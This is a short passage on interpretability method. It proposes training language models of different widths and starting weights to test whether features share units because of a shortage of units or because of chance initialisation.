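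Testing whether features share units because a layer has too few of them or because of chance in the starting weights would require training copies of a language model with different widths and starting weights, then tracking the same features in all of them. Sharing caused by a shortage should become less common in wider layers, while sharing caused by chance should involve different features in copies of the same width. Both causes can affect the same unit, so neither test would be decisive alone.
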